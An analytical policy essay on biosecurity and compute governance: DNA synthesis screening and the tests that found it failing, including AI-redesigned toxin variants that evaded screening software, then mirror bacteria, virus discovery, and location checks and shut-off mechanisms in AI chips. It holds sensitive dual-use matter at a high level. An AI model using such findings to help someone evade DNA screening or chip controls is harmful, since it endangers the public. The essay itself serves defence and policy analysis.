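Companies that make DNA to order also have to decide which customers to trust. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes how researchers design a sequence on a computer and order it like any other laboratory supply. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length ones in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) from EBRC, a US consortium of engineering biologists. Nearly all of this trade is harmless, and much of it goes into medicine. But someone could also order part of what they would need to make a dangerous virus or toxin, so many companies screen orders.

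### How screening works and what it costs

A company that screens orders uses software to compare each one with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If either check raises a doubt, an employee reviews the order and may question the customer before the company ships, refuses or reports it.

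The first check costs very little because free tools can do it, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide written by employees of a funder of screening projects. Checking customers costs more because people do most of it by hand. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check that was at least as accurate cost $1.18. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add between 7 and 20 per cent to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

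The share of the market that screens is harder to determine. By a common estimate, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen voluntarily, account for about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. Because a few large companies can produce most of the output, the share of companies that screen may be lower. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, thinks too few of them screen well, and wants more than 80 per cent of companies to be screening by 2030.

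The target comes partly from a model of a buyer who keeps trying until somebody sells to them or something stops them. In a simplified version, let s be the chance that a randomly chosen company fills a dangerous order, and r the chance that a refusal ends the attempt, because the buyer gives up or the police step in. Then

chance of eventual success = s / (s + r × (1 − s))

Suppose screening catches nine in ten dangerous orders wherever a company uses it, and r is one half. The buyer then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time if a fifth of companies screen, 71 per cent if half do, 44 per cent if four-fifths do, and 18 per cent if all do. The first companies to screen therefore reduce the risk much less than the last ones.

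The formula leaves out people who never place an order because they fear being caught. IFP compares this deterrent to hidden tracking devices in cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced them, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. The comparison is encouraging, but someone set on mass murder may accept more risk than a car thief, who steals for profit and can easily turn to something else.

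### The 1918 ordering test

In 2023 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether companies would refuse a dangerous order. With the FBI's approval, it ordered DNA fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies. The buyer had no ties to influenza research. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who led the group, told the US Senate that 36 of the companies shipped the fragments and that the material would have been enough to make the virus (Esvelt 2024). The group concluded that nearly all the screening practices in use in October 2023 had failed, as quoted in an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

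The test measured whether companies would ship the DNA. Nobody tried to make a virus, so the test could not show whether a small team would have succeeded. Esvelt told the Senate that "thousands of skilled individuals" can now make infectious viruses from commercial DNA, but that was his judgement, not a result of the test. He also said that the 1918 virus "may or may not" cause a new pandemic today.

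Some people dispute what such tests show even about screening. IFP writes that experts hotly debated the methods of a 2025 study that found inadequate screening at many companies. It adds that several unpublished tests, carried out with industry and government, support the general finding. IFP's authors worked on one of these tests and have seen the evidence from two others. Outsiders can't check the tests because the testers are withholding details that could be misused. The finding is still easy to believe, because screening was voluntary and companies that skipped it saved money and rarely faced consequences.

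### The Microsoft-led study

The MIT group tested companies, and a team led by Microsoft tested the screening software that many of them use. AI design tools can now propose versions of a protein that have a different sequence but might do the same job. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, the researchers asked whether the software would recognise redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the confidential two-year project that followed, which covered proteins such as the toxin ricin.

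Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used open-source design software to generate the variants and ran them through the screening tools, which could not detect them reliably. They published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), they followed a practice from software security by privately warning the industry's consortium and experts in federal agencies, and helping to repair the tools, before publishing.

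Particle News' *Microsoft-led study exposes AI biosecurity gap as patches lift detection* reports that the repair took ten months and that three of the four suppliers of screening software installed it. Afterwards the tools caught about 97 per cent of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to still work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a later, harder test in which two of the four repaired tools performed robustly without further changes, beyond what US guidance asked for, and upgrades improved the other two. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, helped to lead the original project, so he knew the problem well, but the later test was not independent.

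The repair was easier to distribute than those from Project Glasswing, because only four suppliers had to change their software, while Anthropic's findings were spread over more than a thousand projects with overworked maintainers. The repair still took most of a year, and others could have found the same gap in that time, since anybody could download the design tools.

Like the MIT test, the study stopped before any laboratory work. The researchers redesigned the proteins on computers and made none of them, so "most likely to still work" was a prediction. IFP describes a laboratory follow-up in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. That is a small sample, and better design tools may give better results. But a redesigned toxin is dangerous only if it passes the screen and still works, and the researchers tested only whether it passes.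 Even a working toxin such as ricin harms only the people exposed to it, because it doesn't spread from person to person as a virus can.

Other researchers would need the team's data to check its work, but the data could also help someone evade screening. The team therefore gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that grants different tiers of access depending on who people are and why they want it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the arrangement running permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement, apparently the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard, which is a risk that comes from spreading true information.

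### A weak barrier and a complete route

Both tests found a weak barrier, but getting past a barrier is only one step in a harmful route. For an attempt to end in catastrophe, someone has to obtain the material, turn it into a working agent and then do enormous damage with it:

P(catastrophe) = P(material) × P(working agent, given material) × P(catastrophe, given agent)

Suppose we believed screening stopped nine attempts in ten, but a test shows it stops only one in ten. Our estimate of the first factor rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If the other two factors multiply to one in 100,000, the estimated chance of catastrophe per attempt rises from one in a million to nine in a million. That increase is a good reason to repair the screening, but the chance is still tiny because the later steps are so hard.

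The tests should hardly raise anyone's estimate of how feasible those later steps are. Companies screened badly because screening costs them money and mostly benefits other people. They also saw little risk, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a weapon. All of this would be true whether or not a small team could make a dangerous virus. The likelihood ratio for a complete cheap route is therefore only a little above 1, but the MIT test is close to proof of the narrower claim that a stranger could have bought the material in 2023.

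The Microsoft study gives somewhat more support to the symmetry claim, because attackers could have found the gap with the same free tools that defenders used. But the tools made only one step of an attack easier, and the repair has since undone most of that effect.

Falling prices are better evidence than either test. According to IFP, the first synthesis of the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002, and the equivalent genetic material now costs less than $1,000. The drop helps both vaccine makers and would-be attackers. But the current figure covers only materials. Trained microbiologists did the 2002 work, and cheaper DNA doesn't give other people their skills.

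### Laboratory skill and help from AI

Sceptics about biological terrorism put most weight on this difference. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and hard to write down. A protocol may leave out how a healthy culture should look or what usually goes wrong at a given stage, because its writers take such things for granted. Sceptics conclude that someone with the right DNA and instructions would probably still fail. The MIT group's commentary, *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* (MIT Media Lab), stresses that genome sequences and detailed protocols are already public. Both views can be right, since Esvelt's own warning to the Senate was about skilled people. The two sides disagree about how many people have the skill and how fast others could acquire it.

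AI could change the answer, because a model can do some of what an experienced colleague does, such as explaining an unclear instruction or suggesting why an experiment failed. The best test so far is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, which IFP's authors helped to fund. It recruited 153 people new to biology for eight weeks of laboratory work and gave some of them access to language models from mid-2025. Access to the models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, but the people who had it did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks.

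These results are compatible, because small gains on each step are hard to see in the final result. If a project has ten steps, and novices complete each one 60 per cent of the time alone and 65 per cent of the time with a model, about 0.6 per cent of them would finish the project alone and 1.3 per cent with the model. With 75 people in each group, an average of about 0.5 people would finish without the model and one with it. A trial of this size could not detect that difference, even though the model had doubled the success rate.

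The 16 out of 17 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people did many of the tasks and one group may have been more able or more motivated. With independent tasks, a result this lopsided would happen less than once in 7,000 trials if the models made no difference. So the trial is good evidence that models of that generation did not turn novices into virologists in eight weeks, and weaker evidence that they helped a little with nearly everything.

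Models have improved since mid-2025, and IFP thinks it more likely than not that this will be the last trial of its kind to find no effect. Screening hardly matters while skill is scarce, but if IFP is right, it will matter more and could become one of the main protections. In the earlier example, suppose better tools raised the two later factors together from one in 100,000 to one in 100. With weak screening, the chance of catastrophe would then be nearly one in 100 per attempt, and good screening would cut it to one in 1,000.

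Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that screening should receive so much attention. In Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a *Science* report, she calls it necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. Those are general barriers, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. IFP agrees that such defences are the long-term solution, but argues that they will take years to build and that screening can help protect people in the meantime.

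### What the law requires

American screening practice developed piecemeal. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describes a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. A framework issued in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but let the companies attest to their own screening.

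On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the main duties. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use approved screening, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the standards institute NIST will verify the screening services, so companies' own assurances will no longer be enough. Researchers who violate the policy can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.

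The policy works through research grants, so it doesn't bind privately funded buyers, and a later administration could change it. NIST's part also depends on funding that isn't guaranteed. NTI wants Congress to extend the duty to all suppliers, and members of both parties have introduced bills to do so in the House and the Senate. One of these bills describes screening as a stopgap while the government reforms its wider oversight of biology. In a June 2026 open letter, signatories including the protein designer and Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to make screening mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Congress had not passed such a law by mid-November.

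The European Union is further from a working system but has proposed a broader rule. In December 2025 the European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, partly because some member states have no rules and the others' rules differ. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers first debated the proposal on 16 June 2026. Both the ministers and the European Parliament must approve it before it becomes law.

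The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and IFP reports that the country's 2025 biological security strategy made mandatory screening a priority. Rules in one country can influence companies elsewhere. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. IFP reports, for example, that a German company began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

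IFP also cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost, or a net £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year, spread across companies, government and science. Each check is cheap, but the total is far more than a small actor could pay. The benefits are the pandemic damage that screening would prevent, so they depend on how likely such pandemics would be without screening, which neither the MIT test nor the Microsoft study measured.

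## Mirror bacteria and virus discovery: protection by leaving research undone

Screening is meant to keep dangerous DNA away from people who might misuse it. A more drastic protection is to leave certain research undone, so that the dangerous organism or knowledge never exists. This takes no equipment and looks almost free. Biologists have proposed it for mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, and for searches for animal viruses that could cause pandemics, work the US government funded for more than a decade.

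### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution proceeds in small steps, so it could not reverse all the molecules at once to produce a mirror bacterium, but scientists might eventually build one.

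A mirror bacterium would work as well on its own as the ordinary bacterium it copied, but other organisms might be unable to stop it. Immune systems detect invaders largely with chiral molecules, which might fit a mirror bacterium no better than a right hand fits a left glove. The viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria, could have the same trouble. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Doctors might develop new treatments for people, but probably nobody could protect every threatened species.

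### How the warning came about

Some of the scientists who gave this warning had earlier wanted to build the organism. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation paid for early work, and Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes one participant, John Glass, as saying that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. Chemists at Purdue University had briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but a mirror microbe then seemed too remote for anyone to study the risk.

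Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began funding Kevin Esvelt, whose group later ran the 1918 ordering test, to look into biosecurity risks, including mirror bacteria. In February 2022 he described his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists about them, and none could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group tried and failed to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

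*Science* published their warning in December 2024, and a 299-page technical report came out with it. The 38 authors included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, along with immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had shared the first US grant for mirror-life technologies. She told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself.

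Adamala and colleagues judged that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that researchers estimate it would take ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. In November 2026, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues repeated the same range of years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.

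That delay was their main reason for going public, because it left time to act before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. They also thought the risk had grown unnoticed, because chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules while biologists were learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, and neither group had followed the other's progress closely. They didn't trust safeguards either. A mirror bacterium designed to die outside the laboratory might evolve or escape through human error, and once it existed, somebody else could make a version without the safeguard.

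The group briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments before publishing. It asked funders to refuse any project that aims to create mirror bacteria, and it opposed producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. It proposed no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue.

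### Scientific objections

Nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one, so the warning depends on inferring how whole organisms would behave from what is known about their molecules. According to slides from a workshop at the US National Academies, most of the feared harm depends on two assumptions, that mirror life would have few predators in the wild and that immune systems would not recognise it.

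Some scientists doubt the supposition about immunity. Certain sugars occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and the immune system can recognise both. Antibodies can also fit an enormous range of shapes, which is why the immunologist Timothy Hand was not worried at first. He changed his mind because the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies, using receptors that are themselves chiral. This weakens the objection from antibodies but doesn't settle how well the whole immune system would cope.

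Others doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive. Uzoigwe hypothesizes in *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* that they would face almost insuperable disadvantages, including in obtaining energy. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would be worse at using many natural nutrients, but argue that having few enemies could make up for it. Laboratory work on mirror molecules could narrow the disagreement about immunity, but competition in soil or seawater is much harder to study safely.

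The best-known critic is Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules. Zhu (2025) calls for scientists to bridge their divergent views in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* He told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". The biotechnologist Andy Ellington ranks the danger at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but he wants more study because so much is unknown.

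These objections are good reasons to lower the estimated probability of disaster, but much weaker reasons to make a mirror bacterium. Its main practical use would be to produce mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. Even if there were only a one in 100 chance that an escaped mirror bacterium would devastate the biosphere, a somewhat cheaper way of making drugs would not be worth that risk. Hardly anyone now proposes to make one, and the current dispute is about how close to that point research should go.

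### Where to stop

Much of that dispute concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Adamala wants research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because she thinks getting from there to a living mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism, and wants mirror ribosomes because they might produce medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemical synthesis can. A ban that begins only at the complete organism would come too late if Adamala is right, but a ban on mirror ribosomes would give up medicines for little extra safety if Zhu is right.

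In September 2025 the National Academies held a two-day workshop on these questions at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the Science authors had helped found. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) records that speakers disagreed about the threat and found significant evidence lacking. One speaker thought it was premature to identify ways to reduce the risk. Ellington had doubts about the danger but suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

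Scientists also met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. UNESCO recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-life cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not fund research leading to such cells. In a March 2026 brief, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could lower the cost and so increase "the range of actors" able to try to make them (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, is convening a group to recommend rules. The group's four co-chairs include a former head of the US drug regulator and the president of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Carnegie Endowment, *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*).

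Binding rules are further off. In July 2026, RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* observed that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Protection so far depends mostly on funders refusing grants and scientists choosing not to do the work. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue against waiting for signs of danger, because few signs are reliable and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work above all with China, and to promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects that others are trying.

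Some participants in the debate have asked who is funding the warnings. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, contrasts the mainstream public funders of early mirror biology with the philanthropies that back the recent warnings and have links to people concerned about existential risk. Coefficient Giving paid for Esvelt's early work and helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports the Carnegie group and requested the workshop. So much shared funding makes independent criticism more valuable, but it doesn't explain why people such as Glass and Adamala turned against a project they had hoped to work on.

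### Why the protection was cheap

Half a billion dollars is about 5,000 times the cost of the HAWK search and more than NASA spent on DART. The protection began with one researcher reading about immunology and making phone calls. Even with the time of 38 experts and several international meetings, it must have cost far less than building the organism would. The symmetry claim therefore fails here, at least for now, because a cheap protection was found while the harm was far too expensive for a small actor to cause.

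In fact, abstention is cheap largely because the harm is expensive. Suppose that N groups are able to create a mirror bacterium, and that over some period each has an independent probability q of ignoring the agreement not to. Then

chance that somebody creates one = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q, the chance that any one capable group goes ahead, is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one does is just under 10 per cent with ten groups and almost 100 per cent with a thousand. (This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone.) Restraint among a few laboratories and funders can therefore work only while few others could do the same research. Finding that such restraint would work is evidence that small actors do not yet have a cheap route to catastrophe, so its likelihood ratio is below 1.

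It can still be evidence about later years. UN advisers expect costs to fall, and biology has seen steep falls before. The materials for a poliovirus genome became at least 300 times cheaper between 2002 and 2026. If the cost of a mirror bacterium fell by the same factor, it would be under $2 million. There is no particular reason to expect that rate, because most of the cost now lies in problems nobody has solved. But solving them once would make the next attempt much cheaper for everybody. Adamala and colleagues similarly point out that others could repeat a published method to build a version without safeguards. Scientists who leave this research undone avoid paying the first and largest part of an attacker's costs.

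Chemists mentioned the danger in 1992, but nobody studied it thoroughly for three decades because it fell between disciplines. That gives some reason to look for other overlooked dangers where fields meet, but one case can't show how many there are or whether any would be cheap to bring about.

### The case for virus discovery

Virus discovery responds to a danger that already exists. HIV, Ebola and the SARS outbreak of 2003 all came from animal viruses, and the next pandemic may too. Supporters want to find such viruses before they infect people. Field teams sample bats, rodents and other animals, and laboratories identify the viruses and assess which might spread among humans.

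The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran a programme of this kind, PREDICT, from 2009 to 2020. It cost about $200 million and found more than 900 previously unknown viruses. In 2018 Dennis Carroll, who had directed USAID's work on emerging threats, and several colleagues proposed a much larger search, the Global Virome Project, in *Science*. They estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses from the families most likely to matter, and that between 631,000 and 827,000 of these might be able to infect people. Finding about 70 per cent of the total would take ten years and $1.2 billion.

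Supporters hope that a map of dangerous viruses will show which farms, markets and forests need watching, and that vaccine and drug developers will be able to prepare for whole families of viruses instead of one known disease. Before Covid-19, for example, researchers had shown in lab tests that remdesivir worked against bat coronaviruses and the ones that cause SARS and MERS, which helped make it an early candidate in 2020. The programmes also train staff and equip laboratories in countries where new diseases are likely to appear.

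### A public list of pandemic viruses

Esvelt mainly objects to the last stage, in which researchers test which viruses could cause a pandemic and publish the answer. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2022, he argued that credibly identifying such a virus would immediately give many people access to a weapon as lethal as a nuclear device. In his view, thousands of people could already make a virus from synthetic DNA, but they don't know which one would spread.

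Suppose researchers have discovered 10,000 animal viruses, ten of which could cause a pandemic. An attacker who picked one at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of getting one of the ten. If researchers then published a list of the 50 most dangerous viruses, and it included all ten, an attacker picking from the list would have a one in five chance, which is 200 times as high. The list would improve vaccine developers' odds by the same amount. But a vaccine takes years and many millions of dollars to develop, while the attacker would benefit as soon as the list came out.

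Screening of DNA orders would still be an obstacle if companies added every listed virus to their databases and nearly all of them screened. The 1918 ordering test suggests that screening would have been unreliable in 2023. The later steps are also hard, and the trial of novices and language models showed that the number of people who could complete them is uncertain.

The value of a list also depends on how well scientists can predict pandemics. In *Nature* in 2018, the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that they can't, because so few of the many animal viruses have caused an epidemic in people. They recommended watching for new infections in people who live or work close to animals. If they are right, a ranking would mislead both attackers and vaccine developers, and the money spent on it would do little good or harm. Better prediction would increase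 both the harm and the benefit, so defenders of the list who answer Esvelt by saying that prediction is unreliable also give up much of their own case.

They would do better to point to the benefits that don't need a ranking, such as trained local staff and drugs that work against a whole family of viruses. Benefits to vaccines are harder to assess. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, then spent most of the following year on trials and manufacturing. Knowing about the virus earlier could have allowed safety trials and some of the manufacturing to start sooner, but trials to show that the vaccine prevented disease would still have had to wait until the virus was infecting people.

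The choice has the same form as Sagan and Ostro's choice about asteroids. Let n be the annual chance of a natural pandemic, f the share of those pandemics that discovery would prevent, and m the annual chance of a pandemic that discovery itself would cause. If the pandemics are equally bad, discovery lowers the total risk only when

f × n > m

With n at 2 per cent and f at 5 per cent, discovery would do net harm if it added more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic each year. There is some historical evidence about n, but nobody has measured f or m, so people who agree on all the biology can still disagree about whether to search.

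### The end of DEEP VZN

In October 2021, USAID announced DEEP VZN (Discovery and Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses), the successor to PREDICT. Washington State University was to lead the project, which was to cost about $125 million over five years. Its researchers planned to collect more than 800,000 samples and expected to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses.

The agency ended the programme in 2023. David Willman, who reported the decision in *The BMJ* that September, found that White House officials had warned early on that the work could accidentally start a pandemic. That danger would exist even if nobody published a list of viruses, because field workers handle animals that carry unknown viruses, and laboratories then store and study the samples. Supporters answer that farmers, hunters and traders meet the same animals every day with far less protection. That is a fair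 point about the field work, but it doesn't address the added risk of taking samples to laboratories in cities.

US rules since then deal mainly with experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, rather than with virus discovery. A federal policy of May 2024 required extra review of such experiments, but it did not count a virus recovered from nature as an enhanced pathogen, even if the virus could cause a pandemic. On 5 May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and called for a stricter policy to replace the 2024 one. The order also directed agencies to stop funding other biological research abroad that could threaten public health, if it takes place in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. That could cover some virus collecting, but it is not a general rule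 about which discoveries researchers may publish. USAID closed in July 2025, but US decisions do not bind other countries' virus hunters.

For the symmetry claim, DEEP VZN is nearly the reverse of mirror bacteria. Scientists could give up mirror bacteria while making one was still enormously expensive. With animal viruses, the materials are already cheap, and the research meant to protect people would have supplied the missing knowledge. A successful $125 million search might have saved every later attacker the cost of their own search. Ending the programme had no direct cost, but we can infer little from that about how cheaply someone could have caused harm, because a government can cancel any grant programme for free, whether or not it is dangerous. The evidence about the cost of causing harm comes from the details of what the programme would have published.

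### What abstention costs

When research is left undone, people lose the knowledge and medicines it would have produced, and no budget records that loss. A patient who would have recovered with a drug that nobody developed will never know about it. This makes the loss look smaller than it is, especially to people who would not have done the research themselves.

Mirror molecules, for example, could make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly and they provoke weaker immune reactions. At an expert meeting in January 2025, participants warned that beneficial work on medicines and materials could stop if governments banned all research labelled "mirror life" (UK government, 2025). "Confronting risks of mirror life", the paper in *Science*, tried to prevent this by leaving individual molecules out of its proposed restrictions. Cautious funders may still avoid anything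 with "mirror" in the title, and Ornes raises the possibility that scientists are censoring themselves out of fear.

The benefits of abandoned research should be compared with those of the next best research rather than with doing nothing. Giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice little if chemists can make the same drugs by other means. Giving up mirror ribosomes could sacrifice considerably more, because Zhu may be right that chemistry is a less efficient substitute. The $125 million for DEEP VZN could have paid for the kind of surveillance that Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen recommended, and the loss would then be only the difference in benefits between the two programmes. If the money went to something unrelated to health, the loss would be everything that virus discovery might have achieved.

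Avoiding research can also prolong the ignorance that justified avoiding it. If nobody studies how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, people will still be relying on the same two suppositions in 20 years, unable to tell whether the ban is saving the biosphere or only delaying some medicines. Adamala and colleagues recommend such studies, conducted openly and internationally, and none would require making a mirror bacterium.

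## Location checks and shut-off mechanisms in AI chips

Scientists can refrain from making mirror bacteria partly because few laboratories could make them. Advanced AI has a similar bottleneck in its hardware. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of firms can design and make them, so a rule that binds those firms affects almost everyone who develops advanced AI. Researchers call this approach compute governance, where "compute" means computing power.

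*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an influential early account of governing AI through chips, argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, AI's other technical ingredients. Large data centres are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. The supply chain is also extremely concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and developing those machines took decades and billions of dollars. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Sastry and colleagues put the American company Nvidia's share of data-centre chip design at over 90 per cent.

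A government can therefore affect the whole field by writing one rule and enforcing it against a few firms. This is cheap only because those firms have already spent billions and the government has the legal power to make them comply, two advantages that a small actor lacks.

The approach works much better for controlling the training of powerful models than their use. As Sastry and colleagues point out, running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a thief with a copy of the weights might escape the controls. Some narrow models may be dangerous despite needing little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given ability requires. If an ability needed 100,000 chips today and the requirement halved every year, about 800 chips would be enough after seven years, and a modest organisation could rent that many. Compute controls can therefore delay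 small actors but probably can't stop them for good. While the controls work, they are evidence that small actors can't yet train the most powerful models themselves, so the likelihood ratio is below 1, as it was for mirror bacteria.

### What a chip could report or refuse to do

Most existing rules on AI chips apply to their sale. Once a chip has left the factory, a regulator has little idea where it is or what it is being used for. Several proposals would build some control into the chip itself.

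The simplest is location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a code that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds,

distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres

If a chip replies to a server within ten milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Even if the signal moved at the full speed of light, the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometres away, so a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in mainland China. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy.

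A second kind of mechanism would limit how chips are used. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would communicate at full speed within an approved group and much more slowly with anything outside it. Owners could still use the chips for ordinary work but couldn't easily combine them into a huge cluster.

Remote disabling is the most far-reaching of these mechanisms. A chip would stop working unless it sent a regulator proof that its owner was following the rules. Whoever controls the mechanism could use it to shut down harmless projects as well as dangerous ones.

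Location checks are probably cheap. Nvidia's free monitoring program, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from how long they take to reply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If such a system cost $10 million a year to run, the annual cost would be $100 per chip, or 0.3 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip. The costs of the other two mechanisms are much less certain. Sastry and colleagues called such devices "highly speculative" and warned that anything added to a chip would probably bring new security risks. A device that must withstand years of tampering by its owner could also cost far more to make than one that only has to work for an honest owner.

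### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

The main US proposal for built-in controls is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a version that would require location verification on exported chips within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense departments would also have to finish a study of further mechanisms within a year of the bill becoming law. The study would cover ways to prevent tampering and to verify what a chip is computing, among other mechanisms, along with their costs and vulnerabilities. Commerce could make these mechanisms compulsory within another two years.

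The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives Commerce up to a year to require some mechanism for detecting smuggled chips, such as timed messages or periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. A buyer who has sold half of its chips to a smuggler could also borrow replacements for the audit, unless the auditors check serial numbers.

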